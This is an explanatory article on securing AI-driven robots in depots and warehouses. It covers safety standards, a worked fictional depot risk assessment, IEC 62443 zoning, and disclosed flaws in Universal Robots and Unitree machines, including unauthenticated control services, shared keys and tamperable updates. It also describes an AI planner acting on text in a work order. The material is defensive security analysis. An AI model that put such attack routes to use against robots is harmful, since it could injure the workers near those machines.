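# Securing work between people and AI-driven robots in companies and government: authentication, trust and oversight

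## Robots, the people around them, and who gives the commands

An AI-driven robot uses a learned model to choose at least some of its tasks or movements, whereas an older machine would follow a fixed program. Companies and public bodies use these robots to carry goods, load other machines, inspect equipment and clean floors, often in rooms where people are working. Putting one to work involves ordinary machine safety, because the robot must not hit anyone. It also involves computer security, because the robot takes its commands over a network, and psychology, because the people nearby have to decide how closely to watch it.

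### The machines

Robots that work near people come in a few body types. A collaborative arm, or cobot, is a jointed arm light and slow enough to work beside a person without a fence if it is set up correctly. Mobile robots drive themselves around a building on wheels, and some have an arm on top. Quadrupeds walk on four legs and can manage stairs and rough ground, which suits them to inspection and patrol. Humanoids have arms, legs and roughly human proportions, so in principle they can use the same doors, shelves and tools as people.

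Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. Robots for commercial work outside the production line are counted separately, as professional service robots. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 of these in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). IFR also counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids and noted that most of their current uses are specialised and often need a person to steer the machine remotely. The service-robot figures come from 238 suppliers and IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry, so they are closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the total. They also don't separate AI-driven robots from robots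 that run fixed programs.

IFR sorts service robots mainly by use, so a quadruped on patrol would fall in its search, rescue and security group. Sales in that group were small, at 3,100 units in 2024, and three-quarters of those were for security services, according to Cleanzine (2025). A modest example from government is the US Defense Logistics Agency's supply center in Richmond, where two robots, Roux and Hibiscus, deliver cafeteria food. *Robots revolutionize DSCR cafeteria*, from the US military's news service DVIDS, describes them as a pilot and as the first robots at any of the agency's recreation and dining sites.

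### The depot

The depot is a fictional government supply depot, used only to give the calculations definite numbers. It has 20 mobile robots, each with an arm. Together they complete 4,000 tasks a day, such as fetching a box from a rack and setting it on a packing bench. Six operators work each of three shifts. One computer, the fleet server, assigns jobs and routes to all the robots, and one AI planner turns incoming work orders into robot actions. The company that sold the robots supports them remotely from its own offices.

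Each robot does 200 of the 4,000 tasks over 24 hours, or about one every seven minutes. Each shift handles about 1,333 tasks, or 222 per operator.

Real government warehouses already have some of these parts. *DLA showcases tech to modernize military logistics* (Heyer, 2026) describes a trial at the Defense Logistics Agency's site in Corpus Christi, Texas, where the team had tagged more than 420 storage locations. Scanners there read radio tags on the stock, some of them on autonomous runs at night, and an AI platform helps staff find missing items. Those tools count the stock, while the depot's robots also pick it up and carry it past people.

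### One command, from work order to motor

Suppose a clerk at the depot enters a work order to move twelve boxes of water filters from rack C14 to packing bench 3. The order is a line of text and a few database fields, which a robot can't act on directly. The AI planner, often a language model or a vision-language model (which also takes images), breaks the order into steps: drive to the rack, find the boxes, grip one, set it on the deck, repeat for the rest, drive to the bench, and unload. The planner is a kind of AI agent, which is software that uses a model to pursue a task by calling tools or commanding machines.

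The steps go to the fleet server, which picks a free robot with enough battery, gives it a route and keeps other robots out of the same narrow aisle. On the robot, motion control converts "grip the box" into a path for the gripper and then into a speed for each joint, and recalculates those speeds many times a second. The motor drives then supply the current needed to reach those speeds.

Learned models can fill more than one of these positions. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) sorts them by their output. Planning models produce a plan or a set of sub-goals, which a downstream controller carries out. Control models produce low-level commands, such as joint velocities or forces. Integrated models do both. The difference matters for security because whenever one program hands a command to another, a third program can inspect the command and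 refuse it. In an integrated model, the hand-over between plan and movement happens inside the model, where nobody can easily read it.

This problem is much smaller with a fixed program, because someone wrote the robot's path in advance, someone else could test it, and the command only starts it. When a model generates the movement on the spot, no one has seen that movement before the robot makes it.

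The models are also not especially mature. Kube and colleagues rated 324 models that can handle objects against 149 criteria for industrial use, and even the best met only a fraction of them. A language model helped make the 48,276 judgements, so the exact scores are somewhat uncertain, although the researchers validated the judgements against those of experts. The broad pattern, in which a model does well on one or two requirements and poorly on the rest, would hold even if a fair number of the judgements were wrong.

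The safety controller sits at the bottom of the chain, between motion control and the motors. It is a separate, tested part of the robot that enforces limits on speed, force and stopping, regardless of what the other software commands. It reads safety sensors such as laser scanners and joint encoders, and slows the robot or cuts power to the motors if the robot is about to cross a limit. A protective stop is one the controller triggers automatically, for instance because a person has come too close, while an emergency stop is one a person triggers by hand to avert harm.

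The safety controller has no information about water filters. If the planner sends the robot to the wrong rack, or has it slowly and gently hand a worker an open blade, the robot does not trigger any of the controller's limits.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, argue for building the safety limits into motion control as well, so that the software sends only commands that respect them. Their controller applies the limits 500 times a second, and if it finds no safe movement, it brakes as hard as the motors allow. It ran on an ordinary Linux computer in a laboratory. In a workplace, it would sit above the safety controller and could not replace it.

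### Ways of sharing the floor

The limits a safety controller enforces depend on how close people come and whether contact is acceptable. The main reference is ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. The scope of the first part of its 2025 edition excludes military, police and public-facing service robots (ISO, 2025). The committee behind the standard discourages the word "cobot". ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard* explains that, in the committee's view, only an application can be collaborative, since any robot can work in a collaborative application with the right external equipment. The application can also make a robot hazardous, as when a small padded arm that is safe with a sponge in its gripper holds a scalpel instead.

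The simplest arrangement is the monitored stop, in which the robot halts when a person enters its area and stays still until the person leaves. The safety controller checks that it stays still. InMotion's *Cobot Safety*, a supplier's guide, gives loading and unloading at a fixed station as the typical use. Nobody shares space with a moving robot, but the robot can't work while anyone is there.

In hand guiding, a person moves the robot arm by hand, often to teach it a position, while the safety controller caps the speed. The operator's movements serve as the commands, and the planner and fleet server are not involved.

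Speed and separation monitoring lets a robot keep moving near people. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot must keep far enough away to stop before contact. This separation distance is calculated from speeds, reaction time and braking. The robot slows as someone approaches and stops if they reach the separation distance. Standard versions assume that the person keeps walking straight at the robot at a constant speed, which can slow the robot a lot. Parma and colleagues set the walking speed at 1.6 metres a second and the smallest permitted gap at 25 centimetres, then replayed recorded human movements beside a simulated arm. Under a standard filter, the arm averaged 15% of its planned pace and finished 41 laps of a pick-and-place circuit in 15,000 seconds. With a controller that let it move around the person, the arm finished 994 laps, but it left its planned path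 to do so, which can cause an arm to hit a shelf or confuse the person next to it.

With power and force limiting, designers assume that the robot will touch people and keep the contact too weak to injure them. Whether contact injures someone depends partly on the robot's speed, its moving mass and the shape of its gripper. The 2025 edition also adds a class for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, with lighter requirements for their controls. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, expects the vast majority of industrial robots to fall outside this class.

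Sources classify these arrangements differently. InMotion lists four, following ISO/TS 15066, the older specification for collaborative robots that the 2025 edition absorbed. IBF Solutions lists three types of collaboration, omitting the monitored stop, which ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* includes among its motion limits as "monitored standstill". A site can mix all four. At the depot, the robots drive under speed and separation monitoring, the arms work under force limits at the packing benches, and a technician gets a monitored stop before reaching in.

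All of this depends on stored settings that quite a few people can change, such as how far the scanner's warning field reaches, how heavy the gripper is, and in which aisles the robot must slow down.

### Who can command or alter a robot

| Role | Work at the depot | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Commands a robot directly, on site or remotely | The current task and movement |
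| Supervisor | Watches one or more robots and steps in when needed | Which robots run, pause or stop |
| Integrator | Combines robot, gripper, software and safeguards into a working whole | Safety limits, maps, task programs |
| Maintainer | Repairs, tests and replaces parts | Sensors, components, software versions |
| Remote vendor staff | Diagnose faults and send updates from the vendor's offices | Software on all the robots at once, and sometimes direct movement |

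One person may hold several of these roles, sometimes without noticing. Nelson Shea (2025), a compliance officer at the robot maker Universal Robots and a long-time leader of standards work in the field, explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* that Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot itself and mainly concerns the manufacturer, while Part 2 covers integration, whoever does it. In the standard's vocabulary, a robot application includes the gripper or tool, the intended use, the task program and the workpiece. It becomes a robot cell once safeguards protect people from it, with or without a fence. Many buyers assemble their own cells and may wrongly assume that Part 2 does not apply to them. The depot's staff, for example, would be doing an integrator's job if they bolted a different gripper to an arm.

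Operators give the most direct commands, but their commands have the most limited effect, since a bad one usually moves one robot once. An integrator who enters the wrong gripper weight, or a vendor engineer who sends out a faulty update, changes every later movement on as many as 20 robots. The operator of a humanoid that needs remote steering may well be a vendor employee in another city.

### Safety, security and two kinds of trust

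A robot is safe if it hurts no one and secure if no one interferes with it. Safety engineers have traditionally planned for worn brakes, failed sensors and tired people, while security engineers plan for deliberate interference. A robot can pass every safety test and still become dangerous after an outsider changes a setting.

An invented case at the depot shows how. Two aisles meet at a corner where the racks block the laser scanners, so the integrator set a speed limit of 0.5 metres a second there. The limit is stored in a map on the fleet server, which accepts map changes from any program on the internal network. An intruder removes the slow zone, and the robots take the corner at their normal 1.5 metres a second. A worker steps out from behind a rack, 80 centimetres ahead of one of them, and the safety controller immediately triggers a protective stop. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds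 and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the robot would have stopped within about 23 centimetres at the old speed. At the new speed it needs about 1.4 metres, so it hits the worker at 1.1 metres a second, fast enough for a heavy machine to break an ankle.

Every component in that case worked, but the design was at fault. It kept a safety-critical limit outside the safety controller, on a server that did not check who was changing the limit.

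Morgan, Herath and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Safety, Trust, Psychosocial, Legal, and Economic Impact of Cyber Attacks*, say that a security breach directly threatens physical safety, and that both safety and human trust depend on security. The paper is a workshop proposal, mostly about robots in homes and social settings, and cites no recorded injury. It shows that specialists take the risk seriously, but not how often breaches cause physical harm. Exposure to the risk is probably growing. All About Industries, reporting on IFR's trends for 2026, lists closer links between office computing and the systems that run physical plant, along with rising demands for safety and security. Nelson Shea notes that the committee also added cybersecurity requirements to the 2025 edition of ISO 10218.

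Authentication checks that a person, robot or program is who or what it claims to be. The fleet server made no such check, and one would have interrupted the depot case early. Authorization determines what an authenticated person, robot or program may do. A vendor technician might log in under her own name and still not be entitled to edit slow zones in the middle of a shift. The fleet server should also apply both checks to the AI planner, first confirming that a plan came from the planner and then refusing any plan that exceeds the planner's permissions.

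Security engineers and psychologists mean very different things by "trust". Technical trust means that one machine accepts another's messages on the basis of keys, certificates and checks. Human trust means that a person is willing to rely on a robot when they have something to lose if it fails. A storekeeper who turns her back on a moving robot arm shows human trust. She cannot see the certificates, so after a month without incidents she would be as relaxed as usual on the day an intruder obtained a valid key.

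Oversight means people watching a robot, stepping in, and reviewing the records afterwards to keep its behaviour within what its owner intends. The number of tasks and operators at the depot limits the form oversight can take. If the operators approved every task before it ran, each would have about two minutes and ten seconds per task throughout an eight-hour shift, with no time to clear a jam or take a break.

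## Assessing safety hazards and security threats together

The depot's operators can't check every task, so someone has to work out in advance which tasks and commands could hurt people. Machine builders do this with a risk assessment, listing the ways a machine could injure someone and rating each one. Security engineers assess attackers and the systems they could reach in a similar way. If two teams do this separately, both could easily miss the risk of someone tampering with the slow zone at the blind corner. The safety team finds a suitable speed limit in place, and the security team finds a map file with nothing secret in it. In a combined assessment, one team works through both sets of questions on a single list.

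### From a list of tasks to a rating

The team starts by listing the robots' tasks and the hazards in each, meaning anything that could cause harm. At the depot, the tasks include fetching and packing, but also charging, cleaning and clearing jams, when people get closest to the machines.

Next, the team lists everyone and everything that can send a command. The people include operators, supervisors, integrators, maintainers and vendor staff. The programs take longer to list, and include the AI planner, the fleet server, the update service and the middleware, which passes messages between the programs on a robot. Carnegie Mellon University researchers count middleware and AI models among the greatest sources of risk in robotic systems, and add that function often comes before security in robotics. The team also lists anyone who can change a stored setting or write text that the planner reads.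 For example, the planner may act on a note that a clerk types into a work order, even though the clerk can't steer the robot.

The team then takes each hazard and looks for a sender that could cause it, on purpose or by mistake. VicOne, a security company, points out that a robot with no broken parts can still become unsafe if it receives a wrong signal, follows a wrong instruction or runs a compromised model. VicOne also argues, according to The Robot Report, that conventional test plans can miss the conditions an attack creates. The company has an interest in this claim because it sells security testing, but the blind corner case supports it, since every part worked there.

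A planner that misreads an instruction can do harm without an attacker. Suppose a clerk adds "urgent, leave by north door" to an order, and the planner parks a robot across the fire exit. Every login and key is valid, and a stationary robot is within all of the safety controller's limits.

The depot scores each hazard's severity from 1 (a bruise) to 4 (death or permanent disability) and its likelihood from 1 (very unlikely) to 4 (likely within a year). It multiplies the two scores and acts on any hazard with a result above 5.

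| Hazard | Accident alone | With an intruder or confused planner | After measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hits a worker at the blind corner | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Robot blocks the fire exit | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Arm squeezes a hand at a packing bench | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

In an ordinary safety assessment, the team would rate only the "accident alone" column and find nothing to fix. For the corner, the depot moves the speed limit into the safety controller and requires a login for map changes. The fleet server rejects any plan that would stop a robot near the exit. At the benches, an arm accepts new force limits only from a technician standing next to it. The team then rates each hazard again, because a promising measure may barely change the score or may create a new hazard.

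These measures make harm less likely but no less severe. Moving the end rack back would be even better, because the scanners could then detect what is around the corner. That would help whether the cause is a weak brake or an intruder.

Multiplying severity by likelihood gives a rare death (4 × 1) the same score as a frequent bruise (1 × 4). Hardly anyone would treat them as equal, so the team should look at every hazard of severity 4, whatever its total score.

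Likelihood is also much harder to estimate for attacks than for worn parts. A manufacturer can measure how often brakes fail, but an intruder chooses when and where to act. The team can at least ask how easily someone could reach the system, and what access and how much skill they would need. The skill required is becoming a weak reason to rate an attack as unlikely. Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known historical bugs when given a body of code and no hints, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

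Attacks also undermine the assumption that separate machines fail separately. Suppose every task takes a robot past the blind corner once, and on one pass in 20,000 a worker steps out too close for a robot at full speed to stop. A fault that makes one robot ignore the slow zone affects 200 passes a day and causes a collision every 100 days on average. An intruder who deletes the slow zone affects all 4,000 daily passes and causes a collision every five days on average, without having to target anyone or time the attack.

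### Zones, conduits and security levels

The likelihood of an attack depends largely on which computers can reach which others. IEC 62443, the international series of standards for securing industrial control systems, has a method for deciding which connections to allow. The site's owner defines the system to protect, roughly estimates the worst consequences, and groups equipment with the same security needs into zones, which are linked by controlled connections called conduits. The owner then compares the risk in each zone with what the organisation will tolerate, examines more closely any zone that exceeds that level, and records and approves the result.

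The standard calls for particular care with safety equipment, wireless devices, temporarily connected equipment (such as a maintenance laptop) and connections from outside networks, all of which the depot has.

Each zone gets a target security level, which describes the attacker it should withstand:

- Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse.
- Level 2 covers a deliberate attack by someone with simple tools, few resources and general skills.
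- Level 3 covers sophisticated methods, moderate resources and specific knowledge of industrial systems.
- Level 4 covers the same sort of expertise with extensive resources and strong motivation, as a hostile government might have.

The standard distinguishes the target level from the level a product can reach and the level the site actually achieves. A fleet server capable of level 3 won't achieve it if the whole shift shares one password. The levels also apply separately to each of seven groups of requirements, including authentication, system integrity, confidentiality and restricted data flow. The depot's safety zone needs very strong integrity but not much confidentiality, because an intruder gains far more by suppressing a stop signal than by reading one.

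| Zone | Contents | Target level | Permitted traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Clerks' computers, work-order system | 1 | Work orders to the planning zone |
| Planning | AI planner | 2 | Plans to the fleet zone |
| Fleet | Fleet server, maps, operators' consoles | 3 | Jobs and routes to the robots |
| Robots | Motion computers and arms on 20 robots | 2 | Status reports to the fleet zone |
| Safety | Safety controllers, scanners, stop buttons | 3 | Stop signals to the robots; new settings only from a technician at the machine |
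| Remote support | The vendor's connection | 2 | Updates and diagnostics to the fleet zone, only while the depot has the connection open |

The fleet zone has a higher target than the robots because one change there affects all 20 robots. The boundary of the safety zone runs inside each robot, between the safety controller and everything else.

Zones alone can't stop an AI planner from sending a harmful plan. A firewall between the planning and fleet zones can check that a message is a plan and that it came from the planner, but the plan that blocks the fire exit passes both checks. Something in the fleet zone has to examine the plan's contents, which is why the measure for the exit was a rule on the fleet server.

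In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published joint guidance on this kind of system, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, including the depot's fleet server and robots. The agencies' four principles are that owners should understand how AI can fail and train their staff accordingly, consider whether a particular use justifies the risk, set up governance and continued testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The agencies also advise against using large language models to make safety decisions.

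At the depot, that means the planner may propose that a robot drive down an aisle, but the safety controller decides whether the robot can keep moving. Whether to use AI at all may matter more. Most work orders already contain a rack number, a bench number and a quantity, which a fixed program can handle. If nine orders in ten are like that, the planner handles only 400 tasks a day instead of 4,000. The guidance has no scoring system or security levels, so it can't replace IEC 62443, but it covers failures of learned models that the older standard's zones don't address.

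### The Universal Robots flaw

A real flaw shows how much separation can help. In May 2026, Universal Robots disclosed a vulnerability in PolyScope 5, the software that runs its collaborative arms. The vulnerability is numbered CVE-2026-8153 in CVE, the public list of known security flaws. The Dashboard Server, a network service in PolyScope 5, accepted commands without a login and passed input to the operating system without properly filtering it. According to Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), anyone who could reach the service could therefore run their own commands on the arm's control computer.

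An arm was exposed only if its owner had switched the service on and an attacker could reach it over the network. Universal Robots says its arms are not meant to be directly accessible from the internet and that company firewalls typically prevent this, so an attack would usually have to come from inside the building. In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, Vera Mens of the security firm Claroty, who found the flaw, said that the networks around these arms are often flat, meaning that any device can reach any other, so an intruder may not find it hard to get a first foothold. An infected workstation on the same factory network would be enough, as TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* points out. Mens considered full control of one arm, which could endanger people, the least severe outcome. A worse one would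 be an intruder taking over the whole fleet and the equipment attached to it.

The fix is to install version 5.25.1 or later. NIST's *CVE-2026-8153 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, listed only versions before 5.21.1 as affected when it appeared on 8 May, so a site running 5.23 would have looked safe to anyone relying on it. The entry came from Teradyne Robotics, the parent of Universal Robots, which means the manufacturer's side published two different numbers, and the higher one is the safer choice.

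For sites that can't update immediately, perhaps because they must retest a certified machine, Universal Robots recommends putting the arm behind a firewall and isolating it from business networks. It also advises owners to switch off the service if they don't use it and to restrict access to specific trusted computers. CISA had no reports of public attacks using the flaw when the company published its advisory.

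Suppose the depot's robots carry these arms, with the service on and the old software installed. Sixty computers share the site's network, and each has a 1% chance per year of being compromised by an intruder. Both numbers are invented for illustration, and the calculation treats infections as independent, though real ones tend to cluster. On a flat network, any of the 60 computers can reach the arms, so the chance that an intruder can reach them is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45% a year.

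With the zones in place, only the fleet server and one maintenance laptop can reach the service directly, and the chance that an intruder gets into at least one of them is about 2%. An intruder who takes over one of the other 58 computers might still find a way through a conduit. If that succeeds one time in ten, the total chance that an intruder reaches the service is about 6%.

On the depot's scale, that is a drop in likelihood from 3 to 2. With a severity of 3 for a serious injury, the score falls from 9 to 6, which is still above the depot's limit of 5. An intruder who gets into the fleet server can still reach all 20 arms. So the depot also has to install the update, which lowers the likelihood of harm from this flaw to 1 and the score to 3. The zones remain useful against flaws that nobody has found yet.

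### What a severity of 9.8 leaves out

Universal Robots gave the flaw 9.8 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), version 3.1. The base score comes from eight inputs. Four describe how easy the attack is: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a user has to do something. Three describe the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning whether an attacker can read data, alter it or stop the system working. The last, scope, is whether the damage extends beyond the component with the flaw.

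CVE-2026-8153 gets the worst rating on every input except scope, which Universal Robots marked as unchanged. The formula turns those ratings into two numbers:

- Effect: 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87
- Ease of attack: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

They add up to 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8. The calculation doesn't consider injury, so a payroll server with the same eight ratings would also get 9.8, although it can't physically injure anyone. IOActive (2026), a security consultancy that has researched robot hacking for about a decade, likewise notes that a flaw in a robot can harm the person beside it, whereas a flaw in a web application leaks data.

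The score can also be too low. In the depot's blind-corner case, the flaw put a worker in hospital, although the intruder, who needed no login, could only edit a map. An assessor who looked at the server alone might rate the effect on integrity as low and the other effects as zero. The effect term is then 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41, and the total is 5.3, or medium. A stricter assessor who rated the integrity effect as high would get 7.5. Both scores are well below the payroll server's.

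Robot security researchers have tried to correct this. The Robot Vulnerability Scoring System from Alias Robotics, a robot security firm, takes account of robot safety and the downstream effects of a flaw. An assessor using such a system can rate the map flaw by the collision it allows. In the forum discussion *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, the case for such a score is that the CVE list identifies flaws but does not include their risk or impact, and robot engineers need both.

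The risk of injury from a software flaw is hard to score because it depends on the site. An arm holding a sponge and an arm holding a scalpel can have the same flaw, and the person who assigns the score usually doesn't know which one a buyer has. CVSS version 4.0 partly addresses this with optional safety fields. One records a danger to people without changing the score. The fields that do change the score are left to the site's owner, and the 9.3 base score that Universal Robots published under version 4.0 does not include them.

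High CVSS scores are also too common to rank robot flaws very well. GCVE's 2020 record *CVE-2020-10279* gives 10 out of 10 to insecure default settings in the operating system of MiR's mobile robots, higher than the score for taking over an arm without a login. The depot would do better to use CVSS as evidence of how easy an attack is and take severity from its own list of hazards.

### What counts of robot flaws can show

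The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database in December 2026. It collects disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software that runs them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which used data up to 16 November:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable over a network or from nearby, out of all assessed records | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
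| Attackable over a network with no login or user action, robots only | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Confirmed evidence of a fix, robots only | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Possible serious effects on physical safety, robots only | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only 8 of the 1,134 records required someone to touch the hardware. For AI software, the share with a confirmed fix was 90%.

The security company VicOne helped build the database and seems to have a larger role in the group. VicOne describes the community as "vendor-neutral", but the group's own profile, *robotichackingcommunity*, on the hacking competition site CTFtime credits the researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7 with organising it. VicOne also sells monitoring and risk assessment for robots. The simple counts come from public disclosures, so these ties are no reason to doubt them. The 81 records with possible safety effects call for more caution because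 they depend on judgement. The group stresses that they are its own analysis and not proven attacks.

Even a perfect count of disclosed flaws wouldn't measure attacks. Each record shows that somebody found and reported a weakness, so the count depends heavily on who is looking and can rise with more research even if attacks don't increase. In the CVE Program's *Our CVE Story From Robot Security Research to Managing Robot Vulnerabilities* (2021), Alias Robotics reported that it had issued more than 30 CVE numbers since February 2020, and that most of the flaws came from its own research. A developer named Joe made a similar point in the older forum discussion, arguing that the US database had few robot entries because people hadn't submitted any.

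The records also omit the number of machines affected. One may concern a few research prototypes, and another every arm a large manufacturer has sold. Even a count of machines can mislead. When a researcher found that one Shark robot vacuum could command others, he saw about 674,000 serial numbers that gave a reply linked to the command feature. Modern Robotics & A.I. points out that this doesn't mean 674,000 vacuums were hacked, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw. VicOne's tally of more than 20 cases in 18 months combines security incidents with disclosures, so it can't give the number of attacks either.

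The database is more useful for deciding where to put defences. Locking the robots in a cage overnight would do little to stop attackers from exploiting flaws over a network or by radio, such as those researchers found in Unitree's G1 humanoid and Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 quadruped. "No confirmed fix" may sometimes mean only that nobody recorded a fix, but a buyer can't assume that one will arrive.

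The same problem affects the equipment around the robots. The Hacker News' *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (December 2026) reported a flaw in CODESYS, software that many manufacturers build into industrial controllers. The flaw affected 26 products, and fixes were available for 13 of them. If the depot's roller doors or charging stations ran on one of the other 13, the depot would have to keep intruders away from the controller until a fix came out, or replace the controller.

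## Deciding which robots to buy and admit

A site that has already installed equipment with an unfixed flaw, such as some CODESYS products, has few good options, but a buyer can ask about fixes before signing. The same questions apply to robots the depot never buys, such as a contractor's floor scrubber or a humanoid a supplier brings in for a two-week demonstration. These machines use the same aisles as the depot's own robots, and perhaps the same wireless network.

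### What to ask for and how to check the answers

A vendor can answer most security questions in good faith and still be wrong, so the depot should borrow two robots and test them before it orders twenty.

| Requirement | What the vendor provides | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Unique credentials | A different key and password for each robot | Try one robot's credentials on the other, where they should fail |
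| Signed updates | Updates with the vendor's digital signature | Offer the robot an altered update and an outdated one, neither of which should install |
| Support period | A written end date for security fixes | Compare it with the planned service life, and with how long the vendor supported its last model |
| Software parts list | Every component and its version | Scan the robot's software for components missing from the list |
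| Record on reported flaws | Past advisories, with fixed versions | Pick three old flaws and count the days from report to fix |
| Outside connections | Every address the robot contacts, and why | Record all its traffic for a week and compare |
| Operation without the vendor's cloud | A list of functions that need the cloud | Cut the internet connection for a full shift and restart the robots midway |

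The first requirement matters because a leaked key exposes every robot that shares it. Suppose each robot has a 1% chance per year of leaking its key, perhaps because someone takes apart a scrapped unit. If each of the depot's 20 robots has its own key, leaks expose an average of 0.2 robots a year. If they all share one key, it has about an 18% chance of leaking and exposing all 20, for an average of 3.6 robots a year. If the vendor has put the same key in 1,000 robots around the world, it will almost certainly leak within a year, however careful the depot is.

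A digital signature lets the robot check that an update came from the vendor and that nobody has changed it since. Encryption serves a different purpose, which is to hide the update's contents. Vendors sometimes offer one when the buyer asked for the other.

The parts list is useful mainly after the purchase. When someone discloses a flaw in a common component, the depot can check the list for that component instead of waiting for the vendor to investigate. The support period, which the EU Cyber Resilience Act will also require vendors to state, determines how long the vendor is likely to keep fixing such flaws.

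If the robots can't work without the vendor's cloud, a two-hour outage would delay about 333 of the depot's 4,000 daily tasks. The test includes a restart partway through because some machines keep working offline until they next need to log in.

A week of recording would catch about 2,000 instances of a message sent every five minutes, but could easily miss one sent monthly. So after the test, the depot should block every address that isn't on the vendor's list.

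### Unitree's record

Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoids and robot dogs, has had trouble with several of these requirements. In September 2025, researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that several of its models protected their Bluetooth set-up feature with the same built-in key. Anyone within radio range who had the key could take full control of a robot, which could then take over others nearby. Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

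That year, researchers at Alias Robotics also recorded the network traffic of a G1, one of Unitree's humanoids. The robot sent sensor and status data to outside servers about every five minutes without notifying its operator. Such data can have an ordinary use, like spotting a failing battery, and the traffic alone doesn't show what the recipients did with it. Still, a buyer who had asked for a list of outside connections could have rejected the robot if the list omitted this one.

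Two more flaws in Unitree robots came to light in February 2026. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, outsiders could obtain the key material that protected Unitree's updates, then alter an update that a robot would still trust. The flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree was selling, although nobody had publicly documented a way to insert an altered update into the delivery process. The second flaw was that the Go2 robot dog did not check who was sending it control messages. NIST's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) notes that an intruder's code could survive a restart.

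In August, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two flaws in the G1 EDU, which Unitree sells as a separate model from the G1. The first, CVE-2026-76639, gives someone on the same local network full control of the computer that moves the robot, without a login. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) attributes it to a combination of faults, including a network service that accepted control messages without authentication, much like the Go2's, and a fixed key that any program on the robot could read.

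The second, CVE-2026-76640, gives the same control to someone within Bluetooth range. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), the attacker needs no pairing or credentials. But The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) adds that the attacker needed key material for that robot. Unitree's cloud service supplied it to anyone with a valid account, because it didn't check whether the account owned the robot. Unitree added that check in July 2026, so an attacker using this route now needs an account tied to the robot or a key obtained earlier.

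Unitree thus seems to have improved on its shared key by giving each robot its own, but then made those keys too easy to obtain. A buyer should ask whether each robot has its own key and who can recover it.

The cloud fix doesn't repair the software on the robot. INCIBE lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected by both flaws, but The Hacker News found no Unitree guidance confirming a fixed version and was still waiting for the company's reply when it published. No one has confirmed whether the flaws affect Unitree's other robots. HOL's tracker entry, *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal* (2026), still listed no fix for the first flaw on 11 October and did not mark it as known to be exploited.

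Unitree's record is more worrying than a single bad flaw, which any manufacturer can ship. Its robot dog and later its humanoid both lacked a check on who sent a command, and G1 EDU owners can't find out which version is safe. Universal Robots' CVE-2026-8153 had a higher severity score, but the company gave its customers a fixed version to install.

### The Pentagon list and the FCC order

The US government has restricted Unitree for reasons that have little to do with these flaws. On 8 June 2026, the Pentagon added it to a list of 188 "Chinese military companies", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives the stated purpose as countering a Chinese strategy of obtaining military technology from companies and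 universities that appear to be civilian. Because the listing is a judgement about the company's ties, a buyer can't use it as a security rating for the robots.

Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has generally been unable to sign or renew contracts with listed companies, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). Restrictions on buying their products through other suppliers begin in June 2027 (B2B News, 2026). A military depot could not buy a robot directly from Unitree, but the list does not stop a city warehouse from doing so.

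The second measure affects many more buyers. On 28 July, the FCC (2026), the US communications regulator, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the US, and equipment on the list can't get it.

The order is best known for covering humanoids and quadrupeds, but its definition also includes autonomous mobile robots, as Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* (2026) notes. Policy Gradients' *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*, from a think tank that supports the order, says it covers warehouse platforms and arms on mobile bases. The depot's robots fit that description. The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* (2026) adds robot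 vacuums and lawn mowers. An arm bolted to a bench seems to fall outside the definition because it doesn't move around.

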